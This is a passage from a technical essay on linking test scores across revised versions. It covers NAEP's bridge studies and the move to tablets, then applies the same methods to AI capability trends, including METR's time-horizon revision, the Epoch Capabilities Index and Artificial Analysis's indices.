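Analysts assume that the items shared by the two tests are as difficult as before, so they attribute any change in results on those items to the students. Suppose the average student's chance of correctly answering shared items of difficulty 0 rises from 50% to 55%. If the items have a slope of 1, the student's ability has risen from 0 to 0.2 under the IRT formula. A new item that the same student has a 45% chance of answering correctly must then have a difficulty of 0.4. Main NAEP typically shares 70% to 80% of its items with the previous assessment, according to *2019 NAEP Transition to DBA and Mode Evaluation*, a technical account on NAEP's results website, The Nation's Report Card.

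With equivalent groups, testers assign students to the two versions at random, so any difference in results comes from the versions or from chance. Analysts can then convert a score x on the new version with

converted score = old average + (old SD / new SD) × (x − new average)

where SD is the standard deviation. If the old version has an average of 240 and an SD of 30, and the new one has an average of 232 and an SD of 32, a score of 264 on the new version becomes 270.

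Shared items give misleading results if they have drifted or if their context has changed, as in the reading anomaly. Equivalent groups avoid that problem, but they show only how two versions compare in one year, not whether students have improved since the last test. A bridge study often combines the two methods by giving one group the old version, whose items link the new results to past ones.

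### The 2004 bridge study

In 2004, NAEP changed many parts of the LTT at once. Besides changing the tape, the answer choices and the accommodations (extra time and other help for some students), it replaced reading passages about outdated issues and dropped questions that required calculators. It also gave each student a booklet on a single subject and moved questions about students' backgrounds to the end. Previously, a student might read a passage, answer questions about it, and then answer questions about their own reading habits.

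According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, NAEP randomly assigned students to the old version of the test or the new one. About 14,000 students in each subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test.

The old version copied the 1999 test as closely as possible. Some booklets kept their science and writing questions, although NAEP had stopped reporting trends in those subjects. NAEP left these questions in place if they were in the first or second of a booklet's three blocks, to preserve the context of the other blocks. It replaced them only if they were in the last block, where they could not affect later questions.

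The two full groups were not equivalent, because the old version excluded many students who needed accommodations. NAEP therefore removed the accommodated students from the data, set the average scores of the two remaining groups equal, and put the accommodated students back. *About the Long-Term Trend Assessment*, from the Nation's Report Card, gives a slightly different account, in which NAEP matched only students whom schools had not identified as having a disability or as still learning English. Matching only those students is safer, because a student with a disability might have taken the old version without accommodations but the new one with them.

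The table shows the results for 9-year-olds in reading.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |

NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* attributes the differences "solely" to the newly included students and credits its rigorous design. This explanation is probably right, but the method partly guarantees that conclusion. If the new questions had been harder for everyone, setting the averages equal would have removed that effect before anyone compared the results.

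A rough calculation shows how the newly included students could have lowered the bottom of the distribution so much more than the top. If they made up 6% of the new sample and averaged 169, compared with 219 for everyone else, the overall average would be 216. If scores in each group also followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 37, the 10th percentile would fall by 5 or 6 points and the 90th by about 1.

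No single correction could fix this. Adding 3 points to every score on the new version would restore the average, but the 10th percentile would still be 4 points too low and the 90th would be 2 points too high. Compressing the scores could return both percentiles to their old values, but only by changing the scores of students whom the revision had not affected. Each student's score was correct, but NAEP now covered a broader population, and adjusting the scores could not change that.

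NAEP therefore published both averages for 2004. The old trend line ends at 219 and the new one starts at 216, on the same scale. Readers can compare earlier years with 219 and later years with 216. If the average was 212 in an earlier year and 220 in a later one, students gained 7 points before the break and 4 after it. That is 11 points in total, although the two scores differ by only 8. The 11-point total assumes that testing the broader population would have lowered the earlier average by 3 points too.

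Haertel says the trend line was restarted, while NCES writes that the link "successfully continues the trend line". The scale continued, but the population changed, so comparisons between scores from before and after 2004 need care.

In the five other combinations of age and subject, the average was 2 points lower on the new version, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But all six averages were lower on the new version, as NAEP had expected, and there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of this if including more students made no difference. The comparison of 13-year-old readers in 1971 and 2025 spans the change in versions, so it may make the later students look slightly worse than they were.

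### Main NAEP's move to tablets

In 2017, main NAEP moved its reading and mathematics tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets. The Nation's Report Card's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment* reports that NAEP adapted about two-thirds of the 2015 mathematics questions to the screen without changing their mathematical content. NAEP also brought its own tablets and local network to every school and began each session with a tutorial.

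A question might still be harder on a screen, so NAEP could not treat the adapted questions as shared items. Instead, in 2017 it randomly assigned students in the same schools to take either the complete 2015 paper test or the tablet version. It first linked the 2017 paper results to the 2015 results through the items they shared. Random assignment had made the paper and tablet groups equivalent, so NAEP could then convert the tablet scores to the paper scale.

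In each subject and grade, about 40,000 students took the paper version and 150,000 took the tablet version, according to NCES (2018), a letter to Louisiana's education chief. The table shows how much higher the average percentage correct was on paper than on tablets, in percentage points. It includes grade 12, which moved to tablets in 2019.

| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 (2017) | 3.7 | 5.3 |
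| Grade 8 (2017) | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Grade 12 (2019) | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Without a link, the move to tablets would have looked like a decline in both subjects at every grade.

A single national correction is fair to every state only if using tablets affects students equally in all of them. Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year's NAEP results?* (2018) reports that Louisiana's education chief, John White, was concerned about students with less experience taking digital tests. American Institutes for Research (2021) confirms that the method assumes the same effect across the whole sample.

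NCES checked this assumption by comparing corrected tablet scores with paper scores in 52 states and other jurisdictions. Of 208 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant difference, and only two did after NCES adjusted for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 10 significant differences, so a few states may have had small effects of their own. In eight of the 21 cases, using the paper scores would have changed the state's trend, and in seven of those eight the tablet scores gave the more favourable trend.

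The study was much less precise for a single state than for the country. In Louisiana, fourth-graders scored 3 points lower in reading on tablets than on paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 500 students per state took each paper test. If scores have a standard deviation of 35, the difference between the paper and tablet averages has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points.

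The evidence for the national trend is stronger. In the 2019 study of grade 12, NAEP adjusted the tablet scores to have the same average and standard deviation as the paper scores. The two distributions then agreed closely at every level, according to The Nation's Report Card, which also found no significant differences for major groups of students. English learners scored 4.6 points lower in reading on tablets, more than twice the standard error, but chance would produce about one such result in 26 comparisons. The simple correction worked because the move to tablets, unlike the 2004 revision, did not change which students NAEP tested.

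### What a bridge study can miss

NAEP's bridge studies have almost always led it to continue the trend line. Every major decision to start a new line has come instead from experts' judgement that the content had changed, according to *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022).

When NAEP revises a framework, it may use three random groups of students. One takes the old version, one the new version, and one a mixture of both. The mixed version shows how the same students do on old and new questions. Analysts check whether the two kinds of question are similarly difficult and reliable, and whether students leave them blank equally often. They also compare the results for major groups of students, and check whether analysing the versions together gives the same IRT estimates for the items as analysing them separately.

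Shepard doubts that these checks can detect every important change in what a test measures. Students who are good at the old skills tend to be good at the new ones, and NAEP builds the new version largely from old questions. Schools also may not have started teaching the new skills yet.

Suppose a revised mathematics test includes questions on a kind of data analysis that few schools teach. In the year of the bridge study, only the strongest students can answer them, so they look like harder versions of the old questions. Ten years later, some states teach the topic and others don't. The new questions now measure something the old ones never did, even though the two versions agreed in the bridge study. Kolen makes a similar point about linking the LTT to main NAEP, and concludes that testers could check such a link only by repeating the study over several years.

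### How linking errors add up

Every link has some random error because it depends on a sample of students. If the errors of k links are independent and each has standard error s, their variances add up to ks². The standard error of a comparison across all the links is therefore

total standard error = s√k

Four links, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, have a combined standard error of 3 points. A 95% confidence interval then extends almost 6 points in each direction, before counting the ordinary sampling error in the two scores being compared. A 4-point gain, like the one 9-year-olds made between 2022 and 2025, could be distinguished from the linking error across one link but not across four.

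Haertel notes that small errors accumulate even when NAEP changes nothing, because it still has to link each assessment to the one before. He adds that the group taking the old version in a bridge study is often much smaller than the group taking the new one, which limits the precision of the link. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 37 and NAEP draws simple random samples. With 2,000 students taking each version, the standard error of the link is about 1.2 points. Testing 20,000 students on the new version alone lowers it to 0.9, while testing 20,000 on each version lowers it to 0.4.

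NCES's *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment* describes how to allow for the link when calculating the uncertainty of tablet results. These calculations cover only random errors. If four links each overstate scores by 1 point, a comparison across all of them will be 4 points too high, however many students took part.

### Kolen's four designs

In 1996 the National Assessment Governing Board suggested that running two tests might be impractical and unnecessary. It planned to make main NAEP the primary measure of trends, but dropped the plan after critics warned that the long trend lines might be lost. Kolen then compared four designs in a paper for the National Research Council, which advises the US government.

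Keeping the LTT unchanged requires no new kind of link and leaves main NAEP free to follow the curriculum. But the questions may drift in difficulty, and their content gradually becomes less relevant. Kolen also objected that the LTT still used statistical methods from the 1980s and that its samples of minority students were too small to measure those students' trends precisely.

A trend test with small updates would avoid some of these problems. NAEP would replace dated or leaked questions and equate each new version with the last, either by giving the two versions to random groups or by including shared questions that represented the whole test. Testers have long experience with this method, so it would not need a large research programme. A separate trend test would also stay better protected from teaching to the test. But NAEP would still have to pay for two tests and could make only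 modest changes to the LTT. If it revised the LTT to resemble main NAEP, it could no longer equate the new version with the old one.

Using only main NAEP would be more efficient, but preserving the old trend would take two studies. In the first, NAEP would give the LTT using both tests' definitions of student groups, to measure the effects of sampling by age versus grade and of recording race differently. In the second, it would link the LTT to main NAEP in the same year. This link would be much weaker than equating because the tests cover different content. Using it for earlier years would require assuming that the content difference had the same effect then. Main NAEP would also have to change less than it had before, or each major revision would need another weak link.

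Kolen's last design would also drop the LTT, but NAEP would run the old and new main tests side by side for some time after each major revision. If the first attempt to link them failed, NAEP could try again with the next few assessments. This design is safer than relying on a single main test, but NAEP would still have to maintain two tests and link different content, and readers might have to follow several score scales at once.

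Kolen considered small updates and overlapping main tests the most promising designs. The case for small updates is stronger because they rely on equating, whereas overlapping main tests would need new linking methods that research might not produce. But equating requires a precise specification of what the test covers, which the LTT lacked.

### Haertel's plan and what NAEP did

In 2004 NAEP made many of the changes Kolen had recommended for an updated trend test. Money remained a problem, and NAEP postponed the LTT planned for 2016, first to 2020 and then to 2024. In December 2016 Haertel proposed combining the fieldwork for the two tests while keeping their questions, scales and trend lines separate.

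Under his plan, NAEP would test everyone between January and March and draw the LTT's students from some of the schools already taking main NAEP. Students in the same room would each take one test or the other. NAEP could spend some of the savings on larger samples of minority students. The LTT would move to a digital device, which would serve only as an "electronic page-turner" and show the old questions with as few changes as possible.

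Haertel considered putting questions from both tests in the same booklet but rejected the idea, partly because the LTT used 15-minute blocks and main NAEP used 25-minute ones. Students might also lose interest when they moved from a colourful, interactive block to one with plain text and simple drawings, which could distort the LTT's trend.

The plan needed another bridge study, because it changed both the season and the format of the test. Haertel described three versions:

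| Groups of 13- and 17-year-olds | What the study would show |
|---|---|
| Two: old season on paper, new season on a digital device | The combined effect of both changes |
| Three: the same two, plus new season on paper | The effect of the season on paper, and of the device in the new season |
| Four: every combination of season and format | The effect of each change, and whether one alters the other |

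Nine-year-olds already took the LTT in the right season, so two groups would be enough for them. For 17-year-olds, the new season would also mean changing the range of birthdates by nine months, and the study could not separate all the resulting effects. Haertel wanted NAEP to run the study within about five years, before children became too unfamiliar with paper tests.

NAEP had not made either of the plan's main changes by 2025. It had brought the LTT back sooner than planned, in 2020, but still gave it on paper and tested 13-year-olds in the autumn. In 2016 NCES had told Haertel that keeping the LTT on paper beside a fully digital main NAEP was "largely infeasible". That proved too pessimistic, but Haertel's concern about unfamiliar answer booklets was reasonable, because students who ticked or circled answer ovals in 2025 created extra work for NAEP's staff.

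More recent proposals concern main NAEP. Content experts reviewed its mathematics framework in 2018, but the new framework was not due to take effect until 2026. Shepard recommends smaller, more frequent updates, like those to the Consumer Price Index, a US measure of inflation. The index's basket of goods and services changes every two years to follow what people buy. With smaller updates, each NAEP assessment would closely resemble the ones just before and after it.

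When Shepard wrote, the governing board had approved new reading and mathematics frameworks for 2026 but had not decided whether to start new trend lines. The existing lines were more than thirty years old, and research on learning had changed greatly since they began. But the set of questions would change only slightly in 2026, so she doubted that a new line would show progress more accurately.

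Shepard accepts that if a test is updated gradually, scores 20 or 30 years apart may not measure quite the same thing. Many small revisions can add up to a large one, and errors accumulate as each version is linked to the one before. The more often NAEP updates its main test, the more it needs a separate trend test for comparisons over decades.

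## Re-testing old AI models on new tests

NAEP has to give the old and new versions of a test to two random groups of children, because children's abilities change as they grow. The 9-year-olds who took the reading test in 1971 are now in their sixties. If someone has kept an AI model's files, though, the model can take a test written years after its release with the same abilities it had at release. Evaluators can therefore change every question and still compare results across the two versions, as long as some of the same models take both.

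Suppose a model scores 70% on an old test and 45% on its replacement. The model hasn't changed, so apart from chance, the 25-point difference comes from the test. A newer model that scores 60% on the replacement is better than the old one, even though the old one scored 70% on the old test.

In January 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used old models this way when it revised one of the most widely cited trend lines in AI.

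### What a time horizon measures

The trend line shows the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits the curve

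P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the IRT formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR takes the difficulties from human timings instead of from the models' answers, which fixes the scale that IRT leaves open.

A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 70% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about six minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in an hour. Some of the uncertainty comes from variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of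 about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, but only 14 took humans eight hours or more. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, a widely used alternative from the UK AI Security Institute.

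METR then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not have used the new setup without major changes to the way models call tools. METR also left out models that had been far from the best of their time, since they were unlikely to affect the trend.

The table shows how many days the best models' time horizon took to double.

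| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The close agreement in the first row partly reflects reused data. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept the old ones, and these three models fix the early end of the trend line. The second row includes none of these old estimates, and its estimated growth in time horizons from 2023 is almost sevenfold a year, compared with 4.6-fold in version 1.0.

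### Why the recent trend became steeper

New tasks, new testing software and a smaller set of models could each have changed the trend. We can check this because some models have estimates under both versions. The table lists the seven models with both estimates in METR's comparison, in order of release, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
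| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A line fitted to just these seven models gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones. This is a 21% fall, the same as in METR's full results, so the choice of models is not the main cause of the fall.

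Most of the fall comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Replacing their estimates but not those of the five later models shortens the doubling time from 174 to 146 days. The same change had little effect on the trend from 2019, because GPT-4 came out near the middle of that period, and lowering points near the middle of a trend line barely changes its slope. GPT-4 is at the start of the trend from 2023, so lowering its estimates makes that line steeper.

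To separate the tasks from the software, METR ran three models in all four combinations, the design that Haertel had proposed for NAEP's change of season and format. Their horizons, again in minutes, were:

| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
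| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon with both the old and the new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. METR concludes that the tasks and random noise caused most of the changes, and the software only a small share.

This is probably right, but the software may have mattered more for the weak models at the start of the trend. GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by a third when only the software changed. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old software, because it ran the tests before the model was withdrawn, and the model's horizon fell by 35%. METR tested the November version on the new tasks in the new software, and its horizon fell by 57%. If that horizon had also fallen by 35%, the doubling time for the seven models would have been 144 days instead of 138. The new software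 could therefore explain a few days of the change, but not most of it.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. NAEP had a similar problem when it wrote new questions for the LTT without a full framework. METR learned from re-testing old models how far its estimates had moved, but not which set of tasks better represents software work.

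METR also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but says this is weak evidence of agreement. The interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely.

### When the long tasks ran out

The revision made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was again imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that took humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues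 could write similar but harder tasks fast enough to keep up.

Because so few tasks were too hard for the models, the results depended increasingly on the statistical method. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR had kept every model's results, so it could apply the correction to all of them without running any model again.

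In an experiment described in the same note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite had no tasks over 30 hours to lower the estimate.

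Other reasonable choices also changed the estimates. Using different curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of these changes affected the newest models more than the older ones, so they would have changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

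The human timings could also be wrong, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of its variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense, because if every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's fastest testers had worked mainly on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

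The human timings are also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

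This finding casts doubt on the steeper trend in version 1.1. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons between 3 and 9 minutes, in the flat part of the scale, where a small difference in performance can change the horizon a lot. The 35% and 57% drops in their horizons may therefore reflect only slightly lower success on the tasks, yet these drops account for most of the change in the doubling time since 2023.

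Claude Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to version 1.1, in May 2026. On the same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR published results on harder tasks six months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

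The new results extend the old plot and use the same unit, which loosely links the two series. But the new tasks matter most at the lengths where version 1.1 had stopped working, so readers should not simply add the new horizons to the end of the old line.

The end of that line is uncertain. METR published a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, but its estimate fell to about 7.6 hours when it tried to correct for errors in the human timings. If the new tasks gave a later model a horizon of 24 hours, that would be twice the 12-hour figure but more than three times the 7.6-hour one. An hour of human time may also represent harder work in the new tasks than in the old ones. Comparing Opus 4.6's results on the old and new tasks would show whether it does, and the model is recent enough to produce useful results on both.

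Some of the new tasks don't fit on the old scale. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Such tasks test judgement that a program can't easily check, so they broaden what the test measures as well as making it harder.

### Replaying the Artificial Analysis index

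Old models can also connect tests that were not designed as a series. The Substack writer who rebuilt the Intelligence Index on an open-ended scale replayed four versions of it, using old leaderboards saved by the Internet Archive.

The method treats the abilities of models already on the scale as known. When the index gains a benchmark, those models' scores on it determine its difficulty, which is then used to place new models on the scale. Suppose two known models have abilities of 1 and 2. If they score 27% and 50% on a new benchmark with a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 2. A new model that scores 62% on it then has an ability of about 2.5.

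In the replay, adding benchmarks did not change the old models' scores at all, because the method keeps old scores fixed. A more informative test re-estimated the same models' abilities from a new set of benchmarks. The new estimates stayed within 1% of the original ones, while the same revision moved Artificial Analysis's published scores by about 30 points on average.

This is encouraging for one author's exercise, but freezing the old scores also preserves any mistakes in them. If the method rates an old model too highly, it will overestimate the difficulty of every benchmark that depends on that model, and then the ability of new models tested on those benchmarks. A 1% change in old models' scores also doesn't show that the method rates new models correctly. For example, a benchmark that is hard for older models because it requires long reasoning may be much easier for a model trained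 to reason.

### How evaluators lose their fixed points

Re-testing works only while the old models remain available, and evaluators can't keep copies of most leading models. METR finished testing o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but could not run them again in Inspect. If METR had started a few months later, the trend might have lost its starting point. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running each model on draft versions of future tests as soon as its developer announces that the model will be retired.

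Evaluators still lose some information when a model is withdrawn, because they can't test it on tasks written later. They need several fixed models from different companies and at different levels of ability, so that a single withdrawal doesn't break the link between old and new tests. At least some of these models should be open-weight.

An evaluator who wants to use the same open-weight model in ten years should store the software that runs it as well as the model's files, because the software can affect its answers. The evaluator should also keep the settings and a set of sample answers to check later answers against. METR notes that for open models it has to find a provider that runs them correctly and consistently without keeping METR's private tasks.

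A commercial model may also change while keeping its name. The developer might update its safety filters, its default settings or the way it runs the model, and the evaluator sees only the answers. Repeating a fixed set of old tasks before each use can reveal a large change but not a small one. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 200 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 54% could easily be chance.

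Some old models can't take new tests under the same conditions as newer models. GPT-3 came out before models were trained to call software tools, so an evaluator would have to build a special harness to run it on an agentic task. A poor result could reflect the harness, the lack of training with tools, or weaker ability at the task. If the trend is meant to track what models could do with the tools available when they were released, it may be better to keep the old result from the old harness.

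Old models may also fail every task on a new test, the reverse of the perfect scores that troubled ETS in the 1980s. The best-fitting ability estimate for a score of zero is infinitely low. A model that fails 100 equally hard tasks could have a true success rate of nearly 3%, or one far closer to zero. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would probably both score zero on a test made up of tasks that take a person a week. Their scores would show no difference between the two models, and little about the test's difficulty except that it was too hard for both.

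Evaluators can work around this by using models of intermediate ability. One test might link GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a harder test might link GPT-5 to the best models of 2026, although the errors in the two links would add up. Evaluators can also keep easy tasks in the suite. Version 1.1 included 66 very short tasks, which provide almost no information about Claude Opus 4.6 but still distinguish between models from the early 2020s.

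## Joining many benchmarks on one statistical scale

Evaluators can't re-test a model that its developer has withdrawn, but they can still use its old scores. If GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on one benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 were both tested on another, then o1 connects GPT-4 to GPT-5, even if those two were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used a large collection of published scores to make many such connections at once. They compared the result to the Rosetta Stone because it translates scores on different benchmarks into a common scale.

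### How the method works

The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the scores at once with the curve used earlier to calculate a test's useful life, score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))), where C is a model's capability and D and a are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ordinary IRT uses answers to individual questions, but evaluators often publish only total scores, so using these let the researchers include many more benchmarks.

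The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts all the scores, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts its estimates to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit uses no release dates, so if newer models get higher capability estimates, that result comes from their scores.

As in ordinary IRT, the scores alone do not determine where the scale's zero point lies. They do not determine the size of its units either, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

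### Placing a model without giving it the old test

Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and test A has a difficulty of 0. Model Y scores 88% on A, so its capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. It scores 12% on B, so B's difficulty must be about 2 units above Y's capability, or about 4.

Model Z is newer and has taken only test B, where it scored 50%. Its capability therefore equals B's difficulty, about 4. The formula predicts that Z would score 98% on the older test, A, so testing it on A would reveal little.

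The method is weak when a linking score is near the maximum. Suppose Y had scored 96% on A and still 12% on B. Its capability would be 3.18 and B's difficulty 5.17. With 98% on A, they would be 3.89 and 5.88. Two more correct answers out of 100 would raise the estimates for B, Z and every later model linked through B by about 0.7 units. A rise from 50% to 52% on A would raise them by only 0.08.

### What the fitted scale showed

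The best models gain an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A shift of 0.7 units in a linking score would therefore look like more than a year of progress. The increase from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65) is about one year's gain at this rate.

These units mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

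time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. The table compares the formula's results for six models with METR's original estimates.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
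| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

The formula gets the broad pattern right, but its estimate is half the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4 and about 30% above it for GPT-5. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a single measure of capability doesn't reflect that Claude models are unusually good at it.

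According to the formula, time horizons would double about every four months at 0.55 units a year, although the paper's main text gives about five months.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and nearly double that, 0.69, after it. METR's data had suggested a similar acceleration. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

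### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the method in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public index that it updates regularly. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia's online dashboard of AI progress shows the best ECI score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average of about 14 points a year.

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every four months. However, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs, so any future agreement between the two will be partly due to that overlap.

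*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new version of the original paper's statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the benchmark scores to find which are plausible. The published ECI is the average of an AI model's plausible values, with a 90% interval around it (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The two AI models that set the scale have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their ECI scores. The interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to those two.

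Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting for random guessing. This rule reduces the risk of linking tests through scores near the maximum, as does the statistical model, which gives little weight to scores near 0% or 100%. A near-perfect score can still distort the scale if little else connects two groups of tests.

Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the reasoning test, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that gain takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. The formula predicts that a model at 174 would score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML can still distinguish a little between the best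 models.

### Artificial Analysis's two indices

Artificial Analysis has the closest match to NAEP's pair of tests. In June 2026 it presented its Intelligence Index as a way of both assessing models and "tracking AI progress". On 27 October it moved the tracking to a separate index, the Progress Index v1.

The Intelligence Index had changed quickly that year. The table compares three versions, using Artificial Analysis's published version history and, for the count of ten tests in version 4.0, VentureBeat.

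| Version | Introduced | Number of tests | Tests carried over from the row above with the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 10 | – |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 10 | SciCode, CritPt, AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | 9 | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

No test is the same in versions 4.0 and 5.0.1, although three tests from 4.0 remain in revised form. To compare a model tested only on 4.0 with one tested only on 5.0.1, an analyst would have to link the two sets through version 4.3, questions kept in the revised tests, or models tested on both sets.

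The Progress Index uses statistics to make such comparisons. Artificial Analysis describes it as an IRT estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations, with no mention of a fixed set of items. The index could keep scores comparable without one, as the ECI does, if the tests taken by different models overlap enough.

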